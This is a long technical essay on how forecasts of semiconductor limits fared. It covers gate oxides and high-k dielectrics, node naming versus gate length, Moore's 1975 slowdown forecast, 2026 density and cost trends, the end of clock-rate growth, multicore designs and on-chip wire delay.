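The industry roadmap coloured a target red when nobody knew of a manufacturable way to meet it. The 1999 and 2001 editions had so many red targets a few years ahead that engineers spoke of a "red brick wall". ITRS (2001) warned that most known technologies were at or near their limits and that the industry would need alternatives to the planar transistor. It added that any industry that relied only on evolving its existing technology would eventually reach fundamental limits.

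The gate oxide was one of the most urgent problems, because it was already only a few atomic layers thick. *CMOS Devices and Beyond (2003)*, a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, compared the leakage that the 2001 roadmap allowed with the simulated leakage of silicon oxynitride, the silicon dioxide with added nitrogen that chipmakers then used. It also listed several replacements for the planar transistor, including the fin-shaped design that the industry later adopted. So the wall marked problems without a manufacturing solution, although researchers already had candidate solutions.

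Chipmakers solved the oxide problem by changing the material. A gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, k, divided by its thickness:

control ∝ k ÷ thickness

Tunnelling, however, falls exponentially as the physical thickness grows. A 5-nanometre layer of an insulator with five times the k of silicon dioxide can control the channel as well as 1 nanometre of oxide, with far less leakage. Intel introduced such a "high-k" insulator, based on hafnium, in its 45 nm process in 2007. Iwai's lecture gives its thickness as equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide.

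This moved the oxide limit a long way. Iwai's group built transistors with a lanthanum-based insulator equivalent to only 0.4 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and measured leakage at a tenth of the level the roadmap allowed. Setting reliability aside, Iwai concluded that gate leakage would not be an obstacle until gates shrank to about 5 nanometres long.

To deal with punch-through, chipmakers changed the transistor's shape. In a planar transistor, the unwanted current runs deep in the silicon, where the gate above has little influence. Intel's 22 nm process raised the channel into a thin upright fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it, so no part of the channel was far from the gate. In the newest processes, the gate surrounds the channel completely. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all use versions of this "gate-all-around" design at the 2 nm node (All About Industries, *The 2-Nanometer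 Process and the Performance Trap*).

The planar transistor also outlasted the roadmap's forecasts. *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* (Iwai, 2009) reported that, in the 2007 edition, double-gate transistors, the family that includes fins, were due to replace planar ones during the 32 nm node. A year later the editors postponed this by four years. In the 2007 edition, materials such as germanium and gallium arsenide were also due to replace silicon in the channel from the 22 nm node, but Intel's 22 nm and 14 nm transistors still had silicon channels. As with extreme ultraviolet light, forecasters expected the successor too soon because they underestimated the technology already in use.

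### Gate lengths and node names

The 10-nanometre limit predicted around 2000 has a better record. Taur's analysis shows the reasoning behind such forecasts. Some electrons always have enough heat energy to cross a transistor that is off, and a shorter channel makes them harder to stop. Taur projected that planar transistors would shrink to a channel length of 20 nanometres at room temperature and nearly 10 if the chip was cooled.

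The 2 nm processes that manufacturers now sell don't disprove this limit, because the names are misleading. Iwai explained in 2009 that, until the 350 nm generation, the name of a process matched its half-pitch, its shortest gate and the width of its metal lines. Then manufacturers learned to trim the resist with an oxygen plasma before etching, which produced gates shorter than the lithography could print. They began naming each process a few generations ahead of its half-pitch, on the grounds that the gates were much smaller. Soon the names no longer matched the gates either.

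The table shows roadmap values, which Iwai reproduced from the 2008 and 2013 editions. The figures for later years are targets.

| Node name | Roadmap year | Half-pitch | Gate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 2007 | 68 nm | 32 nm |
| 22 nm | 2011 | 40 nm | 22 nm |
| 14 nm | 2013 | 40 nm | 20 nm |
| 5 nm | 2019 | 20 nm | 12 nm |
| 1.8 nm | 2025 | 10 nm | 6.7 nm |

The roadmap called for gate length to shrink only threefold between 2013 and 2025, while the number in the node name shrank nearly eightfold. Actual gates shrank even less. In 2016 Iwai showed data suggesting that gate lengths in commercial chips were levelling off near 30 nanometres. The article *2 nm process* gives a gate length of 12 nanometres for a 2 nm-class demonstration chip, which is close to the roadmap's target for 2019 and nearly twice its target for 2025. One demonstration chip is weak evidence, but it suggests that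 the industry has not yet passed the 10-nanometre limit.

Iwai's own forecasts became more pessimistic as the limit approached. In 2009 he expected gates to reach a final length of about 5 nanometres between 2020 and 2030. In 2016 he put the practical limit at 10 to 25 nanometres and expected the industry to reach it within ten years. He said that this warning, unlike earlier ones, was not a false alarm. His main reason was that transistors leak current when switched off, and this leakage rises about a thousandfold when designers halve both the dimensions and the voltages.

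Gate lengths have behaved roughly as Iwai predicted in his 2016 lecture. But he also suggested, with several question marks, that the end might come around the 5 nm node, and manufacturers have since gone on to 3 nm and 2 nm. He also allowed that new generations might keep arriving with smaller and smaller improvements, which is closer to what happened.

Density could keep rising because the gate takes up only part of a transistor's area. *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that a transistor's smallest possible area is roughly the distance from one gate to the next multiplied by the distance from one metal line to the next. In the Intel 4 process, those distances are 50 and 30 nanometres, according to AnandTech's *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail*. Electrical contacts and insulation take up much of the 50 nanometres. Intel halved the area of its high-performance logic cells compared with the previous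 process, mostly by making the cells 41% shorter, while the gates moved only about 17% closer together.

Forecasters who derived a maximum density from a minimum channel length therefore made a second error. According to a 1999 University of Washington course slide, Mead and Hu revised the projection to a channel of 30 nanometres and 5 million transistors per square millimetre. That channel length is within a factor of three of the demonstration chip's gate length, but the density is too low by a factor of about 60.

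### Moore's forecast of a slowdown

Moore's 1975 forecast was also about a limit, and it was largely right. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness". Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) gives the same factors as yearly rates.

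| Source of growth | Total, 1959–1975 | Per year | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer lines | 32 | 1.25 | No slowdown in the near future |
| Larger chips | 20 | 1.20 | No slowdown for several years |
| Cleverness | 100 | 1.33 | At most another factor of 4 in total |

The yearly rates multiply to give a doubling every year. Cleverness is the packing factor in Meindl's later split. Moore saw that little empty space was left to remove. The densest chip on his graph, a charge-coupled-device memory, had no contacts inside its array, and its gates could be at the minimum spacing. He concluded that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

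His own figures imply slightly faster growth than that. Without cleverness, the number of components grows by a factor of 1.25 × 1.20 = 1.5 a year, doubling every 20 months. Semiconductor Digest puts the actual rate through the 1980s and early 1990s closer to 1.6, a doubling every 18 months. It also finds that the slowdown had already begun in 1975. On the old trend, the 64-kilobit memory chip should have appeared in 1976, but it reached the market in 1979. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019), the number of components doubled about every 24 months for some forty years.

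Moore was therefore a few years late on the start of the slowdown and a little pessimistic about the growth that followed. He also expected chips with several million components within ten years, which was slightly too high. Doubling the capacity of 1979's 64-kilobit chip every 18 months gives a one-megabit chip in 1985, with about two million components, since each bit needs a transistor and a capacitor.

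Moore's claim relied less on assumptions about what engineers would tolerate or invent than the proposed limits on transistor size did. A chip cannot have less than zero wasted space, and he could estimate how much remained. He also forecast slower growth rather than a halt, because he had measured how much each of the other factors contributed. Others were naming final limits on line width, but he said only that he saw no basic problems down to at least one micron.

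### Density, cost and memory cells in 2026

Density is still rising, but much more slowly than Moore's law suggests. TSMC says its N2 process fits at least 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area as its 3 nm process (Jones, *IEDM 2025*, 2025). At that rate, doubling the density would take five generations. The generations are also taking longer to arrive. Gwennap reported in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that TSMC's 3 nm chips would ship three years after its 5 nm chips, although the company aims for a new process every two years.

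Absolute densities are less certain than these ratios. *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, which Bohr wrote while at Intel, sets out chipmakers' standard formula, which gives a weight of 0.6 to the density of a very small logic cell and 0.4 to that of a large one. But analysts make different assumptions about the cells, so their estimates differ. TechInsights puts Intel's 18A process at 238 million transistors per square millimetre and N2 at 313 million, while TrendForce reports figures of 184 and 236 million. Real chips also contain memory and analogue circuits, which have different densities. Even the lower figure for N2 is more than 200 times the upper end of Hoeneisen and Mead's ceiling.

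The decline in cost per transistor has slowed more clearly than the growth in density, and it may have stopped. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's 3 nm process offered about 56% more density than 5 nm for about 35% more cost, which makes each transistor about 13% cheaper (1.35/1.56 ≈ 0.87). SemiAnalysis rounds this to 15% and calls it the weakest improvement for a major process in over 50 years.

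Whether N2 makes transistors cheaper depends on the price of a wafer. Jones, who works at TechInsights, put the price of a 3 nm wafer at less than $20,000 for large orders. N2 has 1.15 times the density, so its transistors are cheaper only if a wafer costs less than about $23,000. A widely repeated rumour put the price at $30,000, which would make each transistor at least 30% more expensive. Jones expected large customers to pay less than $30,000, but gave no figure that would show whether the price is below $23,000.

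EEJournal states that the cost per transistor has risen steadily since the 28 nm node, which conflicts with the SemiAnalysis estimate. The SemiAnalysis estimate is easier to trust for the 3 nm step because it shows the density and cost behind its figure. New Electronics' *A question of scale* reports an optimistic projection by Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, that each new node would cut the cost per transistor by 32% while wafer costs rose by 13%. Density would have to multiply by about 1.66 at each node for both to hold, far more than TSMC announced for N2.

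The shrinking of on-chip memory has slowed the most. Processors keep the data they need immediately in SRAM, a fast memory that typically uses six transistors per bit. Fukuzaki writes in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* that SRAM has lagged behind logic since 2018. Designers have compensated for the slower shrinking of other features by using fewer fins in each logic cell, but they cannot shrink SRAM cells this way. Moore made much the same argument in 1975 about charge-coupled memory, whose layout was already so compact that clever design could shrink it little further.

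| TSMC process | Logic density compared with the previous process | Cost per transistor | Area of an SRAM cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | | | 0.021 square microns |
| 3 nm | About 1.56 times | About 13% lower | 0.021 square microns |
| 2 nm | At least 1.15 times | Depends on wafer price | 0.0175 square microns |

The 3 nm row refers to N3E, the version that most customers use. The original 3 nm process had shrunk the SRAM cell by about 5%, but N3E returned to the 5 nm size. When TSMC presented N3E, WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) asked whether the industry had just witnessed the death of SRAM. That was premature, because N2's cell is about 17% smaller than N3E's, as Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports. In the five and a half years between the 5 nm process of 2020 and N2, SRAM density rose by a factor of 1.2 and logic density by about 1.8, while doubling every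 two years would have given a factor of nearly 7.

AI data-centre chips have not yet benefited much from the latest generation of manufacturing processes, 2nm. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (July 2026) found that the first high-volume products to use these processes were phones and laptops. It put TSMC's lead times at more than a year.

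## Clock speed: the limit that held

Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, but processor clock rates almost stopped rising. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, or billions of ticks per second). Twenty years later, its fastest reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts. Clock rates therefore grew about 2.5% a year, after doubling at least every two years in the decade before 2004. The cause had been in print since 1974, yet leading forecasts from around 2000 were still too high by large factors.

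### What sets a clock rate

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal marks them. Between one tick and the next, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates, small groups of transistors that each compute a simple function, and settle at the far end. The shortest possible tick is therefore

clock period = gates in the chain × delay of one gate

Engineers measure the chain in "fanout-of-four" (FO4) delays. One FO4 is the time an inverter, the simplest gate, takes to switch four copies of itself. *Clock Rate versus IPC* (Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, 2000) estimated one FO4 in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) as 360 times the gate length in microns. That gives 90 picoseconds for a 250-nanometre transistor and 12.6 for a 35-nanometre one.

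Designers can speed up the clock by making transistors smaller, which shortens each delay, or by pipelining, which splits the work into more and shorter steps. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the industry roadmap, clock rates had doubled with each generation of chips, with a factor of 1.4 coming from faster transistors and another 1.4 from pipelining.

The second source was running out. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Intel had cut its chains from 53 FO4 in 1992 to 15 in 2000. They doubted that anyone could go below eight FO4, because adding two 64-bit numbers takes at least 5.5 and storing intermediate results takes more time with every extra step. Faster transistors should still have raised clock rates by a factor of 1.4 per generation, but heat prevented that.

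### The power equation

A gate that switches has to charge or discharge a small capacitance, which takes energy. For a whole chip,

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where activity is the share of gates that switch in an average tick. Dennard scaling multiplies all lengths and voltages by about 0.7 in each generation, and the effects on power density cancel out, as the first row of the table below shows.

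*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, points out that designers never followed this rule completely. According to the 2001 roadmap, they had lowered the voltage only to 0.85 of its previous value in each generation, while doubling the clock rate. The table shows the effect on power density if activity stays the same.

| Change per generation | Capacitance | Voltage² | Frequency | Transistors per area | Power density |
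|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Actual practice up to 2001 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed voltage, clock rises with transistor speed | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed voltage, fixed clock | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Meindl gives an even higher figure for scaling at a fixed voltage, with power density rising as the cube of the scaling factor. He assumes that designers also use the extra speed that a stronger electric field gives the transistor.

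Doubling the power density is manageable when a chip uses a few watts, but not when it uses a hundred. In the last row, heat becomes a problem even if clock speed stays the same, which later forced designers to leave parts of their chips idle. To raise clock speed without producing more heat, they needed to keep lowering the voltage.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. How fast it switches depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so a designer who lowers the supply has to lower the threshold too. But the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

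leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold ÷ S)

For a conventional transistor at room temperature, S cannot be less than about 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is. In an ideal device, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold voltage increases leakage tenfold.

The industry nevertheless planned to keep lowering voltages. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), by the chair of the roadmap's design group, lists the targets for high-performance transistors. The supply voltage was to fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.003. Leakage was to rise a thousandfold. Chipmakers did not accept that much leakage, and fast processors still run at around one volt. Since power depends on the square of the voltage, a chip at 0.4 volts would need only about a sixth of the switching power of a one-volt chip at the same clock rate.

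Dennard and colleagues reported leakage in 1974 as the exception to their scaling rule and were particularly concerned about it in small memory circuits, although Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* states that their paper ignored it. In 1995 Dennard and two IBM colleagues, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi, published guidelines for scaling until 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling and expected leakage to remain a fairly minor problem until then.

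That was a good estimate. Intel cancelled its 4 GHz processor in 2004, and Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* reports that the clock race between Intel and AMD had practically stopped, with Intel's hottest chips rated at 130 watts. The limit came from a law of physics and the cost of cooling. Enthusiasts have pushed processors beyond 8 GHz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen, so the transistors can switch faster, but few customers would pay for a computer that needs such cooling.

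### Intel's forecasts for 2000 and 2010

In 1989 Patrick Gelsinger and colleagues at Intel forecast what a microprocessor would look like in 2000. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reviewed that forecast and made another for 2010. The table compares both forecasts with Intel's desktop chips.

| Forecast | Clock rate | Actual | Transistors | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1989 for 2000 | Over 250 MHz | 1,500 MHz | 50 million | 42 million |
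| Made in 2001 for 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

Both forecasts of the transistor count were close. The first clock-speed forecast, "over 250 MHz", was literally true but too low by a factor of six. The second was too high by a factor of six to eight.

Gelsinger and colleagues based the 1989 forecast on twenty years of data, but the long trend was a poor guide because its causes had changed. The data included a flat period in the mid-1980s, which ended when the industry moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses much less power. In the following decade the clock rate rose fiftyfold. Gelsinger attributes a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and 4 to changes in processor design, mainly the deeper pipelines described above.

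The second forecast was close to what the faster, more recent trend would give. Doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz in early 2001 would lead to about 34 GHz in 2010. Gelsinger introduced the new numbers by recalling how bold the 1989 forecast was, so the earlier underestimate may have encouraged the later overestimate.

Gelsinger explained in the same paper why that trend could not continue. He plotted the power that Intel's processors would need by 2008 if transistor counts, chip area and clock rates all kept growing, and concluded that "business as usual" would not work because the power needed would be prohibitive for any practical use. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* reported his accompanying talk. He said that chips on their current path would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by the end of the decade and as hot as the sun's surface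 by 2015, and that he didn't think anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip.

His remedies were also largely the ones the industry adopted: several processors on one chip, special-purpose circuits, larger on-chip memories and multithreading, in which one processor works on a second task while the first waits for data. But his clock forecast reflected neither the constraint he had identified nor these ways around it. Reaching 20 GHz within an acceptable power budget would have required another term in the power equation to fall, and the paper does not show which.

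For someone using expert forecasts, this paper's warning was far more useful than its headline figure of 20 to 30 GHz. The paper supported the warning with a calculation but gave the figure in its summary without one.

### A model of gates and wires

Agarwal and colleagues made a more careful forecast a year before Gelsinger. They took the transistor and wire dimensions that the 1999 roadmap projected, from 250 nanometres in 1997 to 35 in 2014, and calculated the delay of gates, wires and on-chip memories for each generation. Then they simulated 18 standard test programs running on a processor similar to the Alpha 21264, one of the fastest of its time.

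They considered three clock rates. The conservative one allows 16 FO4 for each tick and the aggressive one 8, while the third is the roadmap's own projection. For 35-nanometre transistors, the first two work out as

1 ÷ (16 × 12.6 picoseconds) = 4.96 GHz and 1 ÷ (8 × 12.6 picoseconds) = 9.92 GHz.

The roadmap's 13.5 GHz would leave only 5.9 FO4 for each clock cycle, barely enough for an addition, and they considered that rate unrealistic. For each year, the table's last column gives the highest standard clock rate of any desktop processor Intel sold that year.

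| Year | Conservative | Aggressive | 1999 roadmap | Intel desktop chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.34 GHz | 2.67 GHz | 2.10 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| 2005 | 1.74 GHz | 3.47 GHz | 3.50 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2008 | 2.48 GHz | 4.96 GHz | 6.00 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| 2011 | 3.47 GHz | 6.94 GHz | 10.00 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| 2014 | 4.96 GHz | 9.92 GHz | 13.50 GHz | 4.0 GHz |

Up to 2005, real chips were slightly ahead of the roadmap. Anyone who checked it that year would have concluded that the industry was on course for 13.5 GHz, but growth had already stopped. By 2014, the roadmap's figure was more than three times too high, and the aggressive figure was about two and a half times too high.

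The conservative projection for 2014 was only about 24% too high, but this agreement is partly luck. Clock rates first rose faster than the projection, then stayed flat until it caught up. The model cannot explain this pattern because it includes no limit on power.

In the paper's main forecast, the simulated processor became at most 7.4 times faster over the 17 years, or 12.5% a year. At the industry's usual 55% a year, it would have become 1,720 times faster. The choice of clock rate hardly mattered. At 35 nanometres the roadmap's clock was nearly three times as fast as the conservative one, but every combination the team tested gave a gain of between 6 and 7.5 times. With a faster clock, the processor spends more ticks waiting for signals to cross wires and for data to arrive from memory. At the roadmap's clock rates, and with memories of constant size, instructions completed per tick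 fell from 1.18 to 0.48.

Real processors did much better than the forecast. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* tracks the best results on standard tests that mostly measure the speed of a single program. It puts growth at 52% a year up to 2003, 23% from then until 2011 and 12% from 2011 to 2015. Those rates give a gain of about 90 times from 1997 to 2014, or 30% a year, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 12.

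Some of the gap comes from better compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions, which in some cases also spread a test over several cores. But most of it probably reflects better processor design and the rapid rise in clock rates before 2004. Agarwal and colleagues had limited their forecast to conventional designs, and wrote that only very different ones could do much better. Yet the processors of 2014 were still recognisably based on the design they simulated, with larger memories and more accurate prediction of which instructions would come next.

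Growth in single-program performance did fall to about 12% a year, but roughly a decade later than the paper implied. The team correctly predicted the slowdown at a time when the trend looked healthy, but underestimated how much more performance designers could get from the existing approach.

### How the roadmap was corrected

The roadmap's editors also saw in 2001 that clock rates could not keep doubling. ITRS gives three reasons in the *System Drivers* chapter, and all of them concern the number of gates per tick:

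- A chip cannot generate clean clock pulses shorter than 6 to 8 FO4.
- Each additional pipeline step adds overhead, so the gains diminish.
- Fetching data from the nearest memory or adding two numbers takes about 14 to 16 FO4 in practice.

Power is not one of the three, although a few paragraphs later the same chapter estimates that future processors would draw more than 20 times the power their packages could handle if designers continued with existing techniques. Like Gelsinger's paper, the chapter describes the power constraint but does not use it to set the clock rate.

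Kahng's overview lists the resulting targets: 1.7 GHz in 2001, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010, 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016. The 2010 target was about half of Gelsinger's forecast but still three times the speed of Intel's desktop chips. Later editions repeatedly cut the growth rate, as Kahng recounted in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013).

| Edition | Yearly growth in clock rate | Main reason for the change |
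|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | 41% | Past trend, a doubling every two years |
| 2001 | 26% up to 2007, then 17% | Pipelines could not get much deeper |
| 2007 | 8% | A limit of 130 watts per chip |
| 2011 and 2013 | 4% | Faster transistors would leak too much |

Over twelve years, growth of 41% a year multiplies the clock rate by 64, and growth of 4% by 1.6. The editors added a cap on total power to their stated reasons only in 2007, about three years after chipmakers had run into it. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) put the fastest server processors at 5.5 GHz, less than a third of the 19.3 GHz that the roadmap's 2001 edition had given for 2013.

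The editors thought even the 8% was too high. Kahng writes that clock rates were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the group feared a figure of 0% would stall work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. To keep the chip's calculated power constant, they added a yearly 5% reduction in switching activity, which Kahng describes as "magic".

This is direct evidence that roadmap numbers could be targets rather than forecasts. Confusing the two was understandable, since the foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) says the document "predicts the main trends" over 15 years. Kahng's slides from 2002 list "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's unresolved tensions.

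A researcher who studied these revisions later asked people from the industry whether the earlier editions had failed to foresee the problem or had merely set ambitious targets. Dennard declined to comment on that, but wrote that predicting the future was difficult and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

The remark makes sense as business advice. A company that prepares for faster chips and doesn't get them wastes some research money, but one that plans for a halt can lose its market if its competitors keep improving. A sensible engineer may therefore work towards 20 GHz while thinking it unlikely. An AI forecaster needs to know how likely the engineer thinks it is, which a published target doesn't show.

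### More cores instead of faster ones

Chipmakers still had twice as many transistors to use in each generation, but building one bigger processor was an inefficient way to use them. Fred Pollack of Intel had observed that a new design with twice the area of its predecessor was only about 1.4 times as fast when both used the same manufacturing process. Two copies of the old design take up as much area as the new one and can do up to twice the work of a single copy.

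The power equation also favours several cores. The 2001 roadmap gives the example of replacing one core with two that run at half the frequency and half the voltage. Their combined power is

2 × capacitance × (voltage ÷ 2)² × (frequency ÷ 2) = ¼ × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

so the pair does the same amount of work for a quarter of the switching power. This depends on lowering the voltage, which was exactly what had become difficult. If the voltage stays the same, two cores at half speed use as much power as one at full speed. A more realistic version lowers both voltage and frequency by 20%. Two such cores use about the same power as the original (2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02) and can do 1.6 times the work.

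IBM put two cores on its POWER4 server chip in 2001, and Intel and AMD brought multicore chips to desktop computers in 2005. The roadmap predicted this change but overestimated its pace. The 2001 edition projected that the number of cores would double with each generation, so a single-core design would have reached 16 cores after the four generations scheduled up to 2013. The 2013 edition lists eight cores for a server processor and four for a desktop one, and projects growth of only 1.26 times per generation.

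By then power had become the main concern in almost every kind of chip. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2013) explains that the number of transistors was still doubling with each generation, but the heat that an affordable package could remove had hardly changed. It dates the end of Dennard scaling to the early 2000s.

Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by

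1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

a relation known as Amdahl's law. A program that is 90% parallel runs 4.7 times faster on eight cores, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Much desktop software was less parallel than that, and rewriting it was slow and prone to errors. For such programs the end of faster clocks was a lasting slowdown.

Graphics was at the other extreme, because a chip can calculate millions of pixels independently. Gelsinger had forecast that a microprocessor would perform more than a trillion operations per second in 2010. Intel's desktop processors fell well short, but Nvidia's GTX 480, a graphics chip released that year, passed the mark with a clock of only 1.4 GHz. Its 480 small cores could each do two operations per tick, for a total of 1.3 trillion per second. Gelsinger's forecast of total operations was about right for work that could use such a chip,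 even though chips never reached the clock rate he had based it on.

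## Wires on chips and links between them

Heat stopped clock rates from rising in about 2004, but in the 1990s several engineers expected wires to stop them first. A transistor switches faster as it shrinks, but a wire of a given length carries signals more slowly as it gets thinner, because its resistance rises. Resistance also limits the cables between chips, and AI developers depend on those cables to spread each large training run over thousands of chips.

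### Why thin wires are slow

The transistors on a chip sit at the bottom, and the wires that connect them run through a stack of metal layers above, with an insulator in between. To send a signal, a logic gate has to charge a wire to a new voltage. The wire's resistance opposes the current, and its capacitance is the amount of charge it needs per volt. For a wire of length L, with resistance r and capacitance c per millimetre,

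delay ≈ ½ × (r × L) × (c × L) = ½ × r × c × L²

A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and needs twice the charge, so the signal takes four times as long.

Resistance per millimetre also depends on the wire's cross-section. Halving both the width and the height leaves a quarter of the metal, so r rises fourfold. Capacitance per millimetre hardly changes, because it depends on the wire's proportions, not its size. At the same length, the thinner wire is therefore four times slower. If the wire also shrinks to half its length, its total resistance doubles, its total capacitance halves and its delay stays the same. Gates get faster in the meantime, so even these shorter wires become slower relative to the gates unless manufacturers find better materials or shapes.

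Designers divide long wires into segments with repeaters, which are small amplifying gates. Suppose a signal takes 25 picoseconds to cross one millimetre of bare wire and another 25 to pass through a repeater. The delay in a bare wire grows with the square of its length, so 10 millimetres takes 25 × 10² = 2,500 picoseconds. With a repeater for every millimetre, the same distance takes 10 × (25 + 25) = 500 picoseconds, and the delay grows only in proportion to length.

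Repeaters are best spaced so that the delay of each wire segment is about equal to that of its repeater. The time per millimetre is then proportional to √(r × c × gate delay), where r and c are the wire's resistance and capacitance per millimetre. As chips shrink, r rises and the gate delay falls, and these effects nearly cancel. Ho, Mai and Horowitz (2001), in *The Future of Wires*, calculated that a long wire with repeaters takes about 55 picoseconds per millimetre in a 180-nanometre process and would take about 80 at 35 nanometres. Light covers a millimetre in 3.3 picoseconds, so these wires are far from the speed-of-light limit.

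Repeaters take up space and use power. When they are spaced to minimize delay, their capacitance adds 60% to that of the wire. Ho and colleagues found that accepting a 13% longer delay can cut the total capacitance, and with it the switching energy, by 30%.

### Three warnings

In *Interconnect scaling*, Bohr (1995) called wiring "the real limiter" of high-performance chips. Manufacturers can lower a wire's resistance by making it taller, but the sides of tall wires face each other across a narrow gap, which raises their capacitance. Bohr found that the benefit peaks when a wire is about twice as tall as it is wide. Adding metal layers also helps, but Bohr expected this to reach practical limits "in just a few generations", after which the industry would need new metals, new insulators and better circuit design.

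Matzke (1997), of Texas Instruments, measured the problem in *Will Physical Scalability Sabotage Performance Gains?* by how far a signal can travel in one clock tick. He started from a 600-nanometre process in which a signal could cross 5 millimetres of wire in one gate delay, almost a third of the chip's width. For a 60-nanometre process, he assumed wires a tenth as thick and gates 16 times as fast, and concluded that this distance would shrink by a factor of 160. Better wire technology would then increase it fourfold, to 0.125 millimetres. If a tick lasts 25 gate delays and half of that time goes to wires, a signal can cover 12 such distances, or 1.5 millimetres, which is 5% of the width of the 32-millimetre chip he expected. At 100 nanometres, the share would be 16%.

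This calculation is mistaken because wire delay grows with the square of length, so gates 16 times faster shorten the distance by a factor of only four. The total reduction is then 40-fold, not 160-fold, and the signal covers 6 millimetres per tick, or 19% of the chip. Ho and colleagues' figure of 80 picoseconds per millimetre gives a similar answer, 5 millimetres in a tick of 400 picoseconds. The share of a chip that a signal can reach in one tick was shrinking, as Matzke argued, but more slowly than he calculated.

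Brown reported the third warning, from Meindl, in *SoC interconnect crisis* (2003). Meindl projected that chips would need 80 metal layers by 2014, more than any factory could make, unless designers changed the chips' architecture. He expected about 10 layers to be enough with repeaters.

### Short wires and long wires

Much of the alarm came from a graph in the industry's 1997 roadmap that showed wire delay rising steeply while gate delay fell. Ho and colleagues considered the graph misleading. Its gate delays, about 5 picoseconds at 180 nanometres, were for single transistors driving nothing, while a real gate driving four others took about 90 picoseconds. The graph also assumed a fixed wire length, although most wires on a chip connect neighbouring gates and get shorter when the circuit shrinks.

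They therefore treated the two cases separately. For wires that span a block of 50,000 gates, their optimistic projection had delays keeping pace with gates until the 50-nanometre generation, while their pessimistic one had the wires falling behind by a factor of four over six generations. Wires of a fixed length, without repeaters, fell behind by a factor of two every generation. "Wires are not getting worse, they just are not getting better," Horowitz wrote in the slides *Circuits and Interconnects In Aggressively Scaled CMOS*.

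On this view, the difficulty came from growing complexity, because a signal could still reach about as many gates per clock cycle as before, but chips had far more gates. Ho and colleagues expected designers to divide chips into mostly independent modules and let signals between them take several cycles. Long wires would then add delay without limiting the clock rate.

Ho and colleagues also compared two ways of forecasting. The 1994 roadmap started from expected obstacles, such as the thickness of the gate oxide, and the industry soon outperformed it. The 1997 edition extended recent trends and arrived at clock rates that they thought difficult or impossible to reach. So they gave a range, based on optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about materials.

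### What happened to the wires

Copper replaced aluminium, as Bohr had hoped. Its resistivity in thin films is a third lower, by Ho and colleagues' figures. But a wire's resistance per millimetre roughly doubles with each generation, so copper offset only about half a generation of shrinking. Better insulators gave a similar gain. The optimistic projection was that their dielectric constant, which determines the capacitance, would fall to 1.4. Silicon dioxide's is about 3.9, and most production materials have stayed at around 2.5 or higher. Together, the two changes of material offset little more than one generation of shrinking.

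Chipmakers kept adding wiring layers for much longer than Bohr expected. Ho and colleagues' 180-nanometre process had six layers, IBM's POWER8 server processor had 15 in 2014, and the Intel 4 process had 18 in 2023. Meindl's figure of 10 was thus fairly close for 2014. His figure of 80 was for a chip that nobody tried to build, and anyone who quoted it without that condition would have been wrong by a factor of five.

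Matzke underestimated clock rates. He expected 1.2 gigahertz at 100 nanometres, but Intel was selling desktop processors at more than 3 gigahertz by 2002. He was right that large chips would split into regions too far apart for a signal to travel between them in one clock cycle. At 80 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal on a 2-gigahertz chip covers about 6 millimetres per cycle, less than a quarter of the width of the largest data-centre chips. Graphics chip designers handle this by giving each of many small cores its own nearby memory.

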